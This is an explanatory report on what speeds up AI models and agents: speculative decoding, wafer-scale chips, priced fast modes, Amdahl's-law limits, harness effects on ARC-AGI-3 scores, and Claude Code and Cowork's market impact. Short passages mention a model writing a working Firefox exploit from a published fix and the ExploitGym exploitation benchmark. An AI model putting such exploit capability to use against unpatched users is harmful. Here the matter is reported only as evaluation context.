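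Suppose the draft model gave a proposed token probability q, and the large model gives it probability p. The program accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from all possible tokens, each with probability proportional to its value of max(0, p − q).

Suppose the large model gives "fridge" a probability of 70% and "cupboard" 30%, while the draft model gives each 50%. The program accepts "fridge" whenever the draft model proposes it. It accepts "cupboard" 60% of the time (0.3/0.5), so "cupboard" appears in 30% of all cases. In the remaining 20%, it rejects "cupboard" and writes "fridge" instead, which brings "fridge" to 70%. The final text therefore follows the large model's probabilities exactly, and the draft model affects only the speed.

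In this example the program accepts 80% of the proposed tokens. If that rate holds and each draft has four tokens, one pass of the large model yields an average of (1 − 0.8⁵)/(1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens, including one that the large model supplies. If writing the draft takes a fifth as long as the large model's pass, generation is 2.8 times as fast, compared with 1.6 times at an acceptance rate of 50%. The method therefore works best on predictable text, such as repetitive code. It helps less in large batches, where the chip has less unused computing capacity. DeepSeek offers an optional module for speculative decoding with V4 Pro.

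### Keeping the parameters on the chip

Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, which avoid most of the traffic to separate memory. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Cerebras, 2026) describes how each wafer holds 44 GB of memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The model's parameters stay in that memory, and the intermediate results for each token pass from one wafer to the next.

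The drawback is that each wafer has little memory. The wafers have to hold all of a model's parameters, not just the active ones, so a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would fill 23 of them before any user's cache was added. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), which announced the company's first model to run on Cerebras chips, says that ordinary graphics chips (GPUs) still "deliver the most cost effective tokens for broad usage".

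GPUs can also serve a large model quickly. In *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, Harris (2026) reported that Blackwell chips generate tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra up to eight times as fast in Ultrafast mode as in Standard mode. Harris works for Nvidia, which makes the chips, and he doesn't say how many chips that speed requires or what it costs.

### The same model at several speeds

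Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, then its most capable generally available model, on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fast mode costs twice as much, at $16 and $80, and is up to 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a guide for users of its programming tool, describes fast mode as the same model, with the same quality and capabilities, configured to favour speed over cost efficiency.

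This speed used to cost much more. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price for a speed-up of 2.5 times (Willison, 2026). In May, Anthropic cut the fast mode price to $10 and $50 for its new Opus 4.8, from $30 and $150 for the previous version, VentureBeat reported. The normal price stayed at $5 and $25, so fast mode went from six times the normal price to twice the normal price for the same speed-up.

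The advertised speed-up applies mainly to output tokens per second, not to the time before the first token arrives, according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Fast mode*. If an answer takes 10 seconds to begin and another 30 to write, writing it 2.5 times as fast cuts the total wait from 40 seconds to 22, an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times.

Switching modes partway through a conversation also costs money, because fast mode and standard mode keep separate caches. On the first fast request, the user pays the full input price for the whole conversation so far. For a 500,000-token conversation with Fable 5.2, that is $8. Reading the same tokens from standard mode's cache would cost 10 cents.

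GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI released in February 2026, is fast for a different reason. It is a smaller version of the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex and produces more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips. OpenAI's *Speed* says that Spark, unlike fast mode, is a separate, "less-capable" model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, Spark scored 58.4% and the larger model 77.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*. Users can put some of the time saved into second attempts, which may make up part of the difference.

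Six months later, OpenAI reached a similar speed without using a smaller model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT‑5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times the Standard speed (implying about 54 tokens per second for Standard). OpenAI first offered it to a small group of customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew.

In November, OpenAI was selling an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of two models it released on the 17th. OpenAI claimed that the mode generates tokens up to 4.5 times as fast as the standard one, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*. In a launch message quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Sam Altman singled it out as something "people will really enjoy". Under OpenAI's price list for business customers, those who buy credits pay three times the standard rate for Ultrafast until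 the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

| Product | Speed | Price | Same model as the standard version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode (February 2026) | 2.5 times standard | 6 times standard | yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark (February 2026) | over 1,000 tokens per second | separate usage limits | no, smaller and weaker |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (August 2026) | up to 14 times standard | not announced at the preview | yes |
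| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode (November 2026) | up to 2.5 times standard | 2 times standard | yes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Ultrafast (November 2026) | up to 4.5 times standard | 3 times standard in credits, later 6 times | yes |

The multiples in the table aren't comparable across models, because each is relative to that model's own standard speed. A model can have a small multiple because its standard version is already fast.

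The standard speed can also depend on how a customer connects. WorkOS, a software company, compared agent runs through OpenAI's API with runs through Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The runs took 1,544 seconds through the API and 2,230 through Codex. WorkOS argued that customers who paid for Codex's fast mode were paying to regain speed that API customers already had. These times come from a follow-up test that reproduced an earlier result but had only four runs per group, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

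### How much of a task gets faster

Generating output accounts for only part of the time a task takes. OpenAI estimated how long Codex-Spark needs by adding the time spent generating output, reading input, running tools such as automated tests, and sending data over the network.

Suppose a task needs 6,000 output tokens. At 60 tokens per second, generation takes 100 seconds. Reading the input takes another 10 seconds, tools take 30 and the network takes 10, for a total of 150 seconds. At 1,000 tokens per second, generation takes 6 seconds and the total falls to 56 seconds. Generating output nearly 17 times as fast makes the whole task only 2.7 times as fast.

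The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction f of the time goes to work that becomes s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

S can't exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. In the example, f is two-thirds, so even instant generation would make the task only three times as fast. OpenAI seems to have run into this limit with Spark. It wrote that the model's speed was "just part of the equation", and it cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80%.

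Cerebras compared Ultrafast with standard GPT‑5.6 Sol on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks. Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast, although it can generate tokens up to 14 times as fast. If it reached that maximum during the test, Amdahl's law implies that generation took about 88% of the original time. The rest of the work would then keep the whole job from running more than 8.7 times as fast, however quickly the model generated tokens. Cerebras reported no loss of quality, but it ran the test itself and sells the chips.

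Collab365 argues in *A 14x faster model tier is coming and it is not your bottleneck* that generation speed isn't what holds users back, and there is a good case for this view. People read at roughly five tokens per second, so 54 tokens per second is already ten times as fast as a person can follow. Someone who spends an hour checking a report gains little if it arrives in one minute instead of five. Users who don't want to wait can start several jobs at once and come back later. Similarly, Anthropic's user guide recommends standard mode for long autonomous tasks and for work where cost matters more than time.

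A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens that nobody reads before a short answer appears, and the user has to wait for all of them. Waiting can also change how people work. Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Cerebras, said that tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before he can switch to something else. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street told OpenAI that the speed "enables different ways of using the models".

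Those quotations come from an employee of the seller and a customer whom the seller chose. Better evidence would come from giving the same people similar tasks at both speeds and measuring how much correct work they finish. Speed plausibly helps people who work closely with a model, but without that evidence the size of the benefit is unknown. If nobody is waiting for the answer and there is no deadline, speed is at most a convenience.

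### When a deadline makes speed a capability

With a deadline, speed sets a limit on how much the model can write before it has to act:

| Time available | Tokens at 54 per second | Tokens at 750 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 5 | 75 |
| 1 second | 54 | 750 |
| 1 minute | 3,240 | 45,000 |
| 2 hours | about 390,000 | 5.4 million |

These figures exclude all other delays. They matter most for reasoning models, which often do better when they can write more before answering.

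In a spoken conversation, a pause of more than a second or so starts to feel awkward, so a model's speed limits how much it can work out before its first word. At 54 tokens per second, it has time for a couple of sentences of reasoning, while at 750 it could consider several possible causes of a customer's problem. Speed hardly matters once the model begins to talk, because people speak at only three or four tokens per second. OpenAI lists voice support, including questions that take several steps to answer, among the uses of Ultrafast.

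A robot that has to correct its movements ten times a second has a tenth of a second for each decision. Generating five tokens in that time might be enough for a simple command such as "left 3 cm", and generating 75 would leave room for a short comparison of options. But if the model runs in a distant data centre, network delay may take up much of that time, so a small model on the robot could still do better.

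Some work loses value gradually as it is delayed, with no fixed cutoff. For example, OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast during outages to read logs and look for the cause, and every minute saved reduces the damage. A faster model makes this work more valuable, but a slower model could also do it.

Computer security has both kinds of deadline. An attacker who studies a published security fix has to write a working attack before users install the update, which GLM-5.3 could do for Firefox. A faster model would give attackers more time to use the attack. It would also help defenders find the flaw and write the fix, but it wouldn't make users install the update sooner.

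Extra speed can move the capability frontier only if the deadline is part of the task. If the task is to diagnose a fault within ten seconds and no earlier system could do it, a faster version of an old model that meets the deadline has moved the frontier. Speed-ups can differ in this way from price cuts such as OpenAI's for o3, because rich customers could already buy everything that cut made affordable to others, while before a speed-up there may have been no way to get the answer in time at any price.

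Faster generation lets a model do a new task only if the strong model was previously too slow for it, every faster model was too weak, and nobody can move the deadline. Many tasks don't meet the last condition. For example, a shop could let a customer wait 20 seconds for a good answer, even if it would prefer not to.

### Tests with a time limit

Some tests of AI agents set a time limit, so their results depend partly on how fast the developer runs the model. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created it with OpenAI and other companies. OpenAI tested the GPT‑5.6 models on it with time limits of two and six hours.

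According to a note in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company ran the test on an early version of its API that was faster than the public one. All the runs finished within the two-hour or six-hour limits, but some exceeded them when OpenAI converted the times to the public API's speed. A customer who applied the same limits through the public API might have got a lower score from the same model. OpenAI did not say how many runs were affected.

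According to another note, OpenAI estimated the time of its GPT‑5.6 test runs using a fast API speed, but estimated their cost using the regular API price. That makes the model look quicker than it would be for a customer paying the regular price.

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks in two hours and 30% in six. If it spends all its time generating text, tripling its generation speed would let it do six hours' work in two, so its two-hour score could rise to 30%. If it spends half its time waiting for programs to run, the same change would make it only 1.5 times as fast overall. It would then do three hours' work in two, and its two-hour score would be between 20% and 30%.

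Within the two-hour limit, the threefold speed-up wouldn't help with the 70% of tasks that the model still fails after six hours at the old speed. Some of these might take ten hours at the old speed, so a larger speed-up would bring them within the limit. The model might fail others however long it works. A single score can't distinguish these cases, but scores at several time limits can help. More speed would probably help if the score is still rising at six hours, and probably wouldn't if it has levelled off.

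A time limit works like the $300 cap in Epoch AI's test on open mathematics problems, except that a developer can raise its model's score with faster chips instead of lower prices.

### Why more copies can't replace speed

Many copies of a slow model can match the total output of a fast one, and on some tasks that is good enough. Cerebras ran GPT‑5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. But the questions are independent, so seven copies of Fable 5, each answering a seventh of them, would have taken about as long as Ultrafast.

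Copies are much less useful when each step depends on the result of the last. Suppose an agent is looking for a fault in a program and uses each test result to choose the next test. If it runs 60 tests at one minute each, the search takes an hour. Sixty copies can't run one test each, because nobody knows what the second test should be until the first has finished.

The copies could prepare for every possible result instead. If each test has three possible results, covering every path through ten tests takes 59,049 copies, and all but one would be wasted. Fewer copies are needed when the results are easy to predict, for the same reason that speculative decoding works best on predictable text. But in research, the results that are hardest to predict tend to be the most valuable.

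Most large projects mix independent and dependent work. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents, which are additional copies of a model that work on parts of the job. Suppose 90% of a project can be divided among subagents and the other 10% must be done in order. By Amdahl's law, 100 subagents make the project 9.2 times as fast, and 1,000 make it only 9.9 times as fast.

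If every agent also writes 2.5 times as fast, and generation takes up all the time, the speed-up with 100 subagents rises to almost 23 times. At double the price per token, the same work costs twice as much, but 100 fast agents finish it in less than half the time that 1,000 standard agents would need.

A faster model is more flexible than several slow copies running in parallel, because it can speed up both dependent steps and independent jobs, while the copies only help with independent jobs. But it is usually more expensive. Cerebras itself suggests using Ultrafast for the few problems that need close attention and Standard for routine tasks that can run in parallel.

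### The limit on faster AI research

Research depends on sequences of experiments, so faster models could speed up the development of AI. In its August announcement, OpenAI said its staff commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, the company saw this loop "tightening to support multiple iterations during the workday".

Suppose a research project spends 40% of its time waiting for experiments, such as training runs, and the other 60% on work that a model can do, such as writing code and analysing results. A faster model shortens only the 60%:

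| How much faster the model works | Overall speed-up | Share of the remaining time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 63% |
| 4.5 times | 1.9 times | 75% |
| 14 times | 2.3 times | 90% |
| no limit | 2.5 times | 100% |

The overall speed-up can't exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5 times. Increasing the model's speed-up from 4.5-fold to 14-fold adds only about 20% to the pace of research. After that, almost all the remaining time is spent waiting, so a lab would gain more from shorter experiments or more chips than from a faster model.

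The strongest reason to doubt this ceiling is that the 40% could shrink. A model that uses more reasoning to choose experiments could make some of them unnecessary, or replace a large experiment with a small one that answers the same question. If that halved the waiting, the ceiling would rise to five times the original pace.

Some experiments also consist largely of generating text. Reinforcement learning requires many answers from the model being trained, and testing a finished model requires answers to thousands of questions. Most of these answers don't depend on one another, so a lab can already generate them in large batches, where throughput matters more than latency. Generating each answer faster helps mainly when one very long answer delays everything else.

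Faster generation could even make researchers wait longer. In the batching example, generating the same number of tokens at 2.5 times the speed required twice as many chips. If a lab takes the extra chips from its training runs, its researchers get their code sooner but have to wait longer for experimental results.

OpenAI didn't report how many more iterations its staff completed with Ultrafast or how much of the overnight work had been generation. If the batch was mostly training runs, faster generation would not have made it fit into a working day. When the work does fit, a researcher can run three experiments in turn during the day and use each result to choose the next question, instead of choosing all three questions the day before and running the experiments side by side overnight.

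## Claude Code, Cowork and other software built around a model

A company can also change what people do with a model by writing better software around it. This software, often called packaging, includes both interfaces and harnesses. An *interface* brings an ability the model already has to more people, as ChatGPT's chat window did. A *harness* gives the model tools, memory and a loop to act in, which can let it finish tasks it would otherwise fail.

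Many products built around a model supply both an interface and a harness. Suppose a bookkeeper wants to enter 300 photographed receipts in a spreadsheet. If a model can already do this for a programmer who types commands, a window with a button for choosing the folder is an interface. If the model always loses track of which receipts it has entered after 80 of them, software that records the finished ones is part of a harness.

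### How an agent works through a task

An *agent* is a model that a harness runs in a loop. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to find out why an online shop sometimes charges tax twice.

The harness gives the model the request and a list of available actions, such as opening a file or running a command. The model outputs a search for every file that mentions tax, and the harness returns those files. Without this step, the model would have to write the repair without the shop's code, and might produce a sensible repair for a function that doesn't exist.

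The model then outputs an instruction to change one line, and the harness carries it out. In a plain chat window, the model could only write out the change, and the programmer would have to copy it into the right file, perhaps dozens of times.

Next, the harness runs the shop's automated tests and adds the output to the conversation. One test fails because the change has removed tax from gift cards altogether. Without this output, the model would have reported that it had fixed the fault, but now it can read the error and revise the line. The loop repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

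Revision matters more as tasks get longer. If a task takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in only 30% of attempts. If it can use test results to find and fix four-fifths of its mistakes, it finishes with none left in 79% of attempts. This gain depends on the tests, since any mistakes they miss stay in the code.

The loop also fills the model's context, the limited amount of text it can read at once. If each step adds 5,000 tokens and the limit is 200,000, the context is full after 40 steps. The simplest harnesses then drop the oldest text, which may include the original request. Others use *compaction*, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the old text.

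*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested when lost memory makes an agent fail. The agent saw a fact early in an episode and later had to pick it out of ten options. With its full history, OpenAI's small model gpt-6-luna succeeded in all 200 episodes. When the harness had dropped the fact, the model still succeeded every time if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 episodes if it couldn't. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 also succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up, but in none when it couldn't, because it declined to guess.

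Dropping old text also cost more. With gpt-6-luna, the shortened history used 10–16% fewer tokens, but the bill was about three to four times as high because removing the start of a conversation loses much of the discount for input the model has already processed.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small two-dimensional games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A model gets credit for each level it clears. Later levels count for more, and the model gets less credit if it needs more actions than people typically did.

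On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

Both harnesses send the model a record of the game so far, but they differ in what they keep. The Standard harness keeps the model's visible replies and tells the model it can write notes to itself. It discards the model's private reasoning after every action and drops the oldest turns once the record passes 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter uses features that each developer designed for its own models. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next and uses compaction when the record gets long.

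| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

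The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher in the Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, so it moved the price-performance frontier as well as raising the score.

The bottom rows of the table suggest how this happened. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort (the "none" setting) as with low effort. With no reasoning effort, the model may do its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do some of that thinking in private reasoning, which the harness discards. If so, the Adapter had little private reasoning to preserve at the "none" setting, and most of the 61-point gain there probably came from compaction.

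ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies because every model gets the same minimal interface and has to choose what to write down. The test partly measures how well it chooses. Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand of its own for positions, rules and unfinished plans. The Next Web admitted that it, like many others, had mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses by setting Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large rise.

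A neutral harness can still suit some models better than others. Five weeks before the Astra results, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, which the Standard harness discards. When OpenAI ran GPT‑5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was defending its own model's low score, but ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

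Sol's result is better evidence about harnesses than Astra's 99.9%, because nothing about Sol was new. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, so the new score added no capability for people who used those products. It showed that the Standard score had badly underestimated what Sol could do with a better memory.

### Which part of the harness mattered

Lencevicius also changed the Standard harness one piece at a time until it matched the Adapter. The experiment used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games.

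| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dropped (Standard) | yes | no | 9.2 |
| summarized | yes | no | 63.1 |
| summarized | no | no | 36.3 |
| summarized (Provider Adapter) | no | yes | 71.8 |

Replacing dropped turns with summaries closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses. Removing a one-sentence invitation to take notes then caused a 27-point drop, which keeping the private reasoning more than offset. Notes and retained reasoning therefore seem to be partial substitutes, since both give the model a record of what it has worked out.

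These averages are shaky because they count only one run per game. On one game, two Standard runs scored 58 and 18, and the summarizing harness without notes scored 71 in one run and 18 in the run that replaced it. Counting the 71 instead would cut the share of the gap credited to retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. Lencevicius also chose games with a large published gap, so the effect is probably smaller on other games.

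ARC Prize's own runs of the same Google model on all 25 public games fit the memory explanation. With the Standard harness, the model cleared 83% of the early levels it reached and 58% of the later ones. With the Adapter, it cleared 94% and 84%. The gap is wider late in a game, when more of the record has disappeared. But Lencevicius warns that the gap could be wider on later levels simply because nearly every run clears the early ones.

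### How much training a harness is worth

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared five kinds of such improvements before companies sold agents widely. It reviewed published results for tools, prompting methods, *scaffolding* (software that organizes a model's work, much like a harness), ways of choosing between answers, and generating new training data.

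Because each improvement helped on different tasks, they converted the gains to a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same gain in performance. Suppose again that performance rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A tool that adds 7 points is then equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute, because 10^0.7 is about 5, and one that adds 13 points is equivalent to a 20-fold increase.

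Most of the surveyed improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase. They were also cheap, since the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The estimates came from other people's results on models that are now very old, and a tool worth 20 times the compute on one test may not help at all on another.

Lencevicius's memory test also shows a limit of this unit. Once the harness has dropped a fact that the agent can't look up, a model can only guess, however much compute its developer spent on training. Extra training could help only by teaching the model to write the fact down before the harness drops it. Inviting gpt-6-luna to take notes modestly raised its success rate, from 7.5% to 28.5%, while keeping the full history raised it to 100%.

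### Claude Code

Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025 alongside a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It works in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and runs the kind of loop described above. Anthropic made it widely available in May, alongside two new models, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

By July, Anthropic was reporting over $200 million in annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) from Claude Code and three million downloads a week, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). In December it reported over $1 billion, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. InterCapital, an investment company, gives $2.5 billion for February 2026 but cites no source.

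The harness alone probably does not explain the growth, because each major launch came with a stronger model. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, just before the jump from $1 billion to $2.5 billion that InterCapital describes. Cursor, a rival programming product that also used Anthropic's models, increased its annualized revenue tenfold to $500 million between November 2024 and June 2025. The simultaneous growth of two products built on the same models suggests that the models had become good enough to work in a loop. Earlier models had often failed at this. Auto-GPT, which put GPT-4 in a similar loop in 2023, quickly became popular but was notorious for getting stuck.

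OpenAI released its own terminal agent, Codex CLI, in April 2025, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. The timing suggests they were responding to Claude Code, but both companies were already working on programming agents and might have released these anyway.

### Cowork and the fall in software shares

Customers were soon using Claude Code for work other than programming. Willison (2026) writes in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that he had long called it a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, because so many computer tasks can be done by running commands. But few office workers use a terminal.

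Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026. A user picks a folder, describes a job and lets Claude read, edit and create files there. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) describes the product as built on the same foundations as Claude Code, in "a more approachable form for non-coding tasks". At first, only customers who paid $100 or $200 a month could use it (Nolan, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic opened it to subscribers on its $20 plan.

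Cowork's launch post doesn't name a model, but the strongest one Anthropic sold at the time was Opus 4.5, which customers had been using since November. Cowork is therefore a fairly good example of a new interface without a new model, though Anthropic also added ready-made instructions that improved the documents Claude produced. aicentral's *Cowork* quotes early testers at the media company Every, who disliked the interface but thought the combination of background work, access to local files and these instructions was new. A programmer could already have put together much the same thing in Claude Code.

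On 30 January, Anthropic added 11 plug-ins for fields such as law, sales, finance and marketing. A plug-in adds instructions, data connections and commands without retraining the model. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* gives the example of a company that connects Claude to its customer records, teaches it the company's sales process and sets up a command for researching customers.

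The following Tuesday, 3 February, shares in companies that sell software and data to those professions fell sharply. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost 15.8%, its largest one-day fall on record, and LegalZoom lost 19.7%, according to *Anthropic’s new AI tool sends shudders through software stocks* (Gold and Towfighi, 2026). ITPro put the week's losses among software and services companies in the S&P 500 at $830 billion.

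Anthropic didn't release Opus 4.6 until two days later, so investors were not reacting to a new model. Some feared companies would build their own tools instead of buying software. Others worried that software companies that charge per user would lose income if AI let their customers employ fewer people. Both fears depend on how many people use AI at work, and a better interface can change that without any advance in capability.

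The plug-ins don't explain the whole fall. The Straits Times' *An AI threat is causing a sell-off in software and advertising stocks* reported that Thomson Reuters was down 33% for the year after losing nearly 18% on Tuesday. It must therefore have lost about 18% in January, mostly before the plug-ins existed, and it had fallen 22% in 2025. The British company RELX, which sells legal data, had lost almost half its value since the previous February. The French advertising group Publicis fell just after publishing its results. The plug-ins also came out on Friday, so investors had all of Monday to respond before Tuesday's fall.

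Some analysts thought the market had overreacted. Nick Dempsey of Barclays doubted that general AI models could replace industry-specific expertise, and Aurelion Research called the selling "sentiment driven". Gold and Towfighi compared the selling with the fall in Nvidia's share price after the release of DeepSeek-R1, which a year later had not caused the disruption investors feared.

The worry persisted into November 2026, when The Information's *ServiceNow Builds an AI Weapon to Target Salesforce Customers* reported that software shares were falling again after a late-summer rally, and gave Cowork's spread into legal, finance and sales work as one possible reason. Microsoft's shares fell about 2% that month after Anthropic launched tools for spreadsheets, whiteboards and data dashboards, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets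 to Rival Excel* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same week, and that release may also have contributed to the fall.

The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier. In the filing, made before a planned public share sale, Anthropic credited demand for its models, wider adoption by companies, and products including Claude Code and Cowork. Its accounts don't show how much of the growth came from products. Anthropic planned to reinvest revenue in research, staff and computing, so a popular interface can help pay for the next model.

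Office work may still be the smaller part of this. Employers pay an average of under $75 a month for each business user of Claude who doesn't write code, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026).

### Whether the model or the system has the ability

When a model does better in a new harness, one possible interpretation is that it already had the ability and the harness revealed it. The Provider Adapter, for example, contains no information about ARC-AGI-3's games. Astra worked out every rule itself, and the harness only kept it from losing its conclusions.

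But a harness can also contain the answer. Researchers at Duke University tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a hand-crafted harness, and it scored 97.1% on a game they already knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reported. Much of the ability behind the first score evidently came from the people who built the harness. If a model is credited with every ability that some harness could draw out of it, then Opus 4.6 could play the first game, but only with people supplying the strategy.

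A reasonable test is whether the harness also helps with tasks its builders had not seen. Retained reasoning and compaction pass this test because OpenAI designed them for general use and similar features also helped Google's model. Similarly, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to Noqta.

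Some results depend on both the model and the software around it. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Astra produced everything specific to the game and ran its code in an environment that people provided. ARC Prize counts this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no such tools.

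The alternative is to attribute capabilities to the whole system. This fits how people use AI, since a company that replaces a data subscription with Cowork cares only whether the work gets done. It also fits the definition of the capability frontier, which refers to AI systems, not models. So a harness moves the frontier if it lets an old model do something that no system could do before. Cowork probably didn't move it, because Claude Code could already do most of the same work.

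But looking only at existing systems is a poor way to judge a model before its release. Once a developer sells access, customers will put the model in thousands of harnesses, including some that nobody has thought of yet. The developer therefore needs to know the model's latent ability, meaning what it could do in the best harness anyone is likely to build. It can never measure this fully, but a test in a harness that discards the model's memory will underestimate it.

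Abilities that first depend on a harness can also become part of the model later. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) predicts that the most general ideas from independent harnesses will end up in model developers' own products and then in the models themselves. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first got from GPT-3 with special prompts. Developers now train their models to do it.

Limits based on training compute are therefore incomplete for a developer that wants to restrain progress. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were equivalent to more than the fourfold increase in effective compute that triggered Anthropic's full safety tests in 2024, and they needed little or no training. Anthropic partly allowed for such improvements by also requiring new tests after six months of them had accumulated. It can apply this rule to its own harnesses, but customers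 and rivals can build other harnesses around the same model at any time.

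## GPT-5.6 and efficiency gains that feed model development

In July 2026, OpenAI described three kinds of saving that had made its GPT‑5.6 models cheaper to run, one of which was harness improvements. The family consists of Sol, the most capable model; Terra, a mid-priced one; and Luna, the cheapest. Sol did part of the engineering behind these savings. If cheaper models also help a company build better ones, efficiency gains could eventually move the capability frontier as well as the price-performance frontier.

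### What OpenAI made more efficient

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) covers the models, the inference software and the harness.

OpenAI trained the models to complete tasks and to take a direct path in doing so. Sam Altman called Sol 54% more token-efficient on agentic coding tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If that means 54% more work per token, the same task takes 35% fewer tokens.

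In inference, OpenAI described four improvements:

- *Load balancing* spreads requests across regions, copies of the model and individual chips, so that some chips don't sit idle while others fall behind. Sol analysed customer traffic, found imbalances that engineers had overlooked and tested new ways to route requests. OpenAI said this "dramatically" reduced costs but gave no figure.
- *Kernels* are the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. Sol found work that the chip could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, and rewrote the kernels accordingly. Together with other kernel improvements, this cut the cost of serving the model by 20%.
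- *Speculative decoding* relies on a small draft model. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model and supervised the training, stepping in when hardware failed. Token-generation efficiency rose by more than 15%.
- *Serving configuration* includes batch size and the way a model is divided among chips. The best settings depend on the length of prompts and answers, and engineers had relied on rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to test. Sol tuned the settings for each kind of work, again with no published figure.

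The harness matters because an agent may call the model 30 times in one task and repeat any waste each time. OpenAI's harness loads tool descriptions only when the model needs them and limits a tool's output to 10,000 tokens by default. It also adds new material only at the end of the conversation, which preserves the discount for input the model has already processed.

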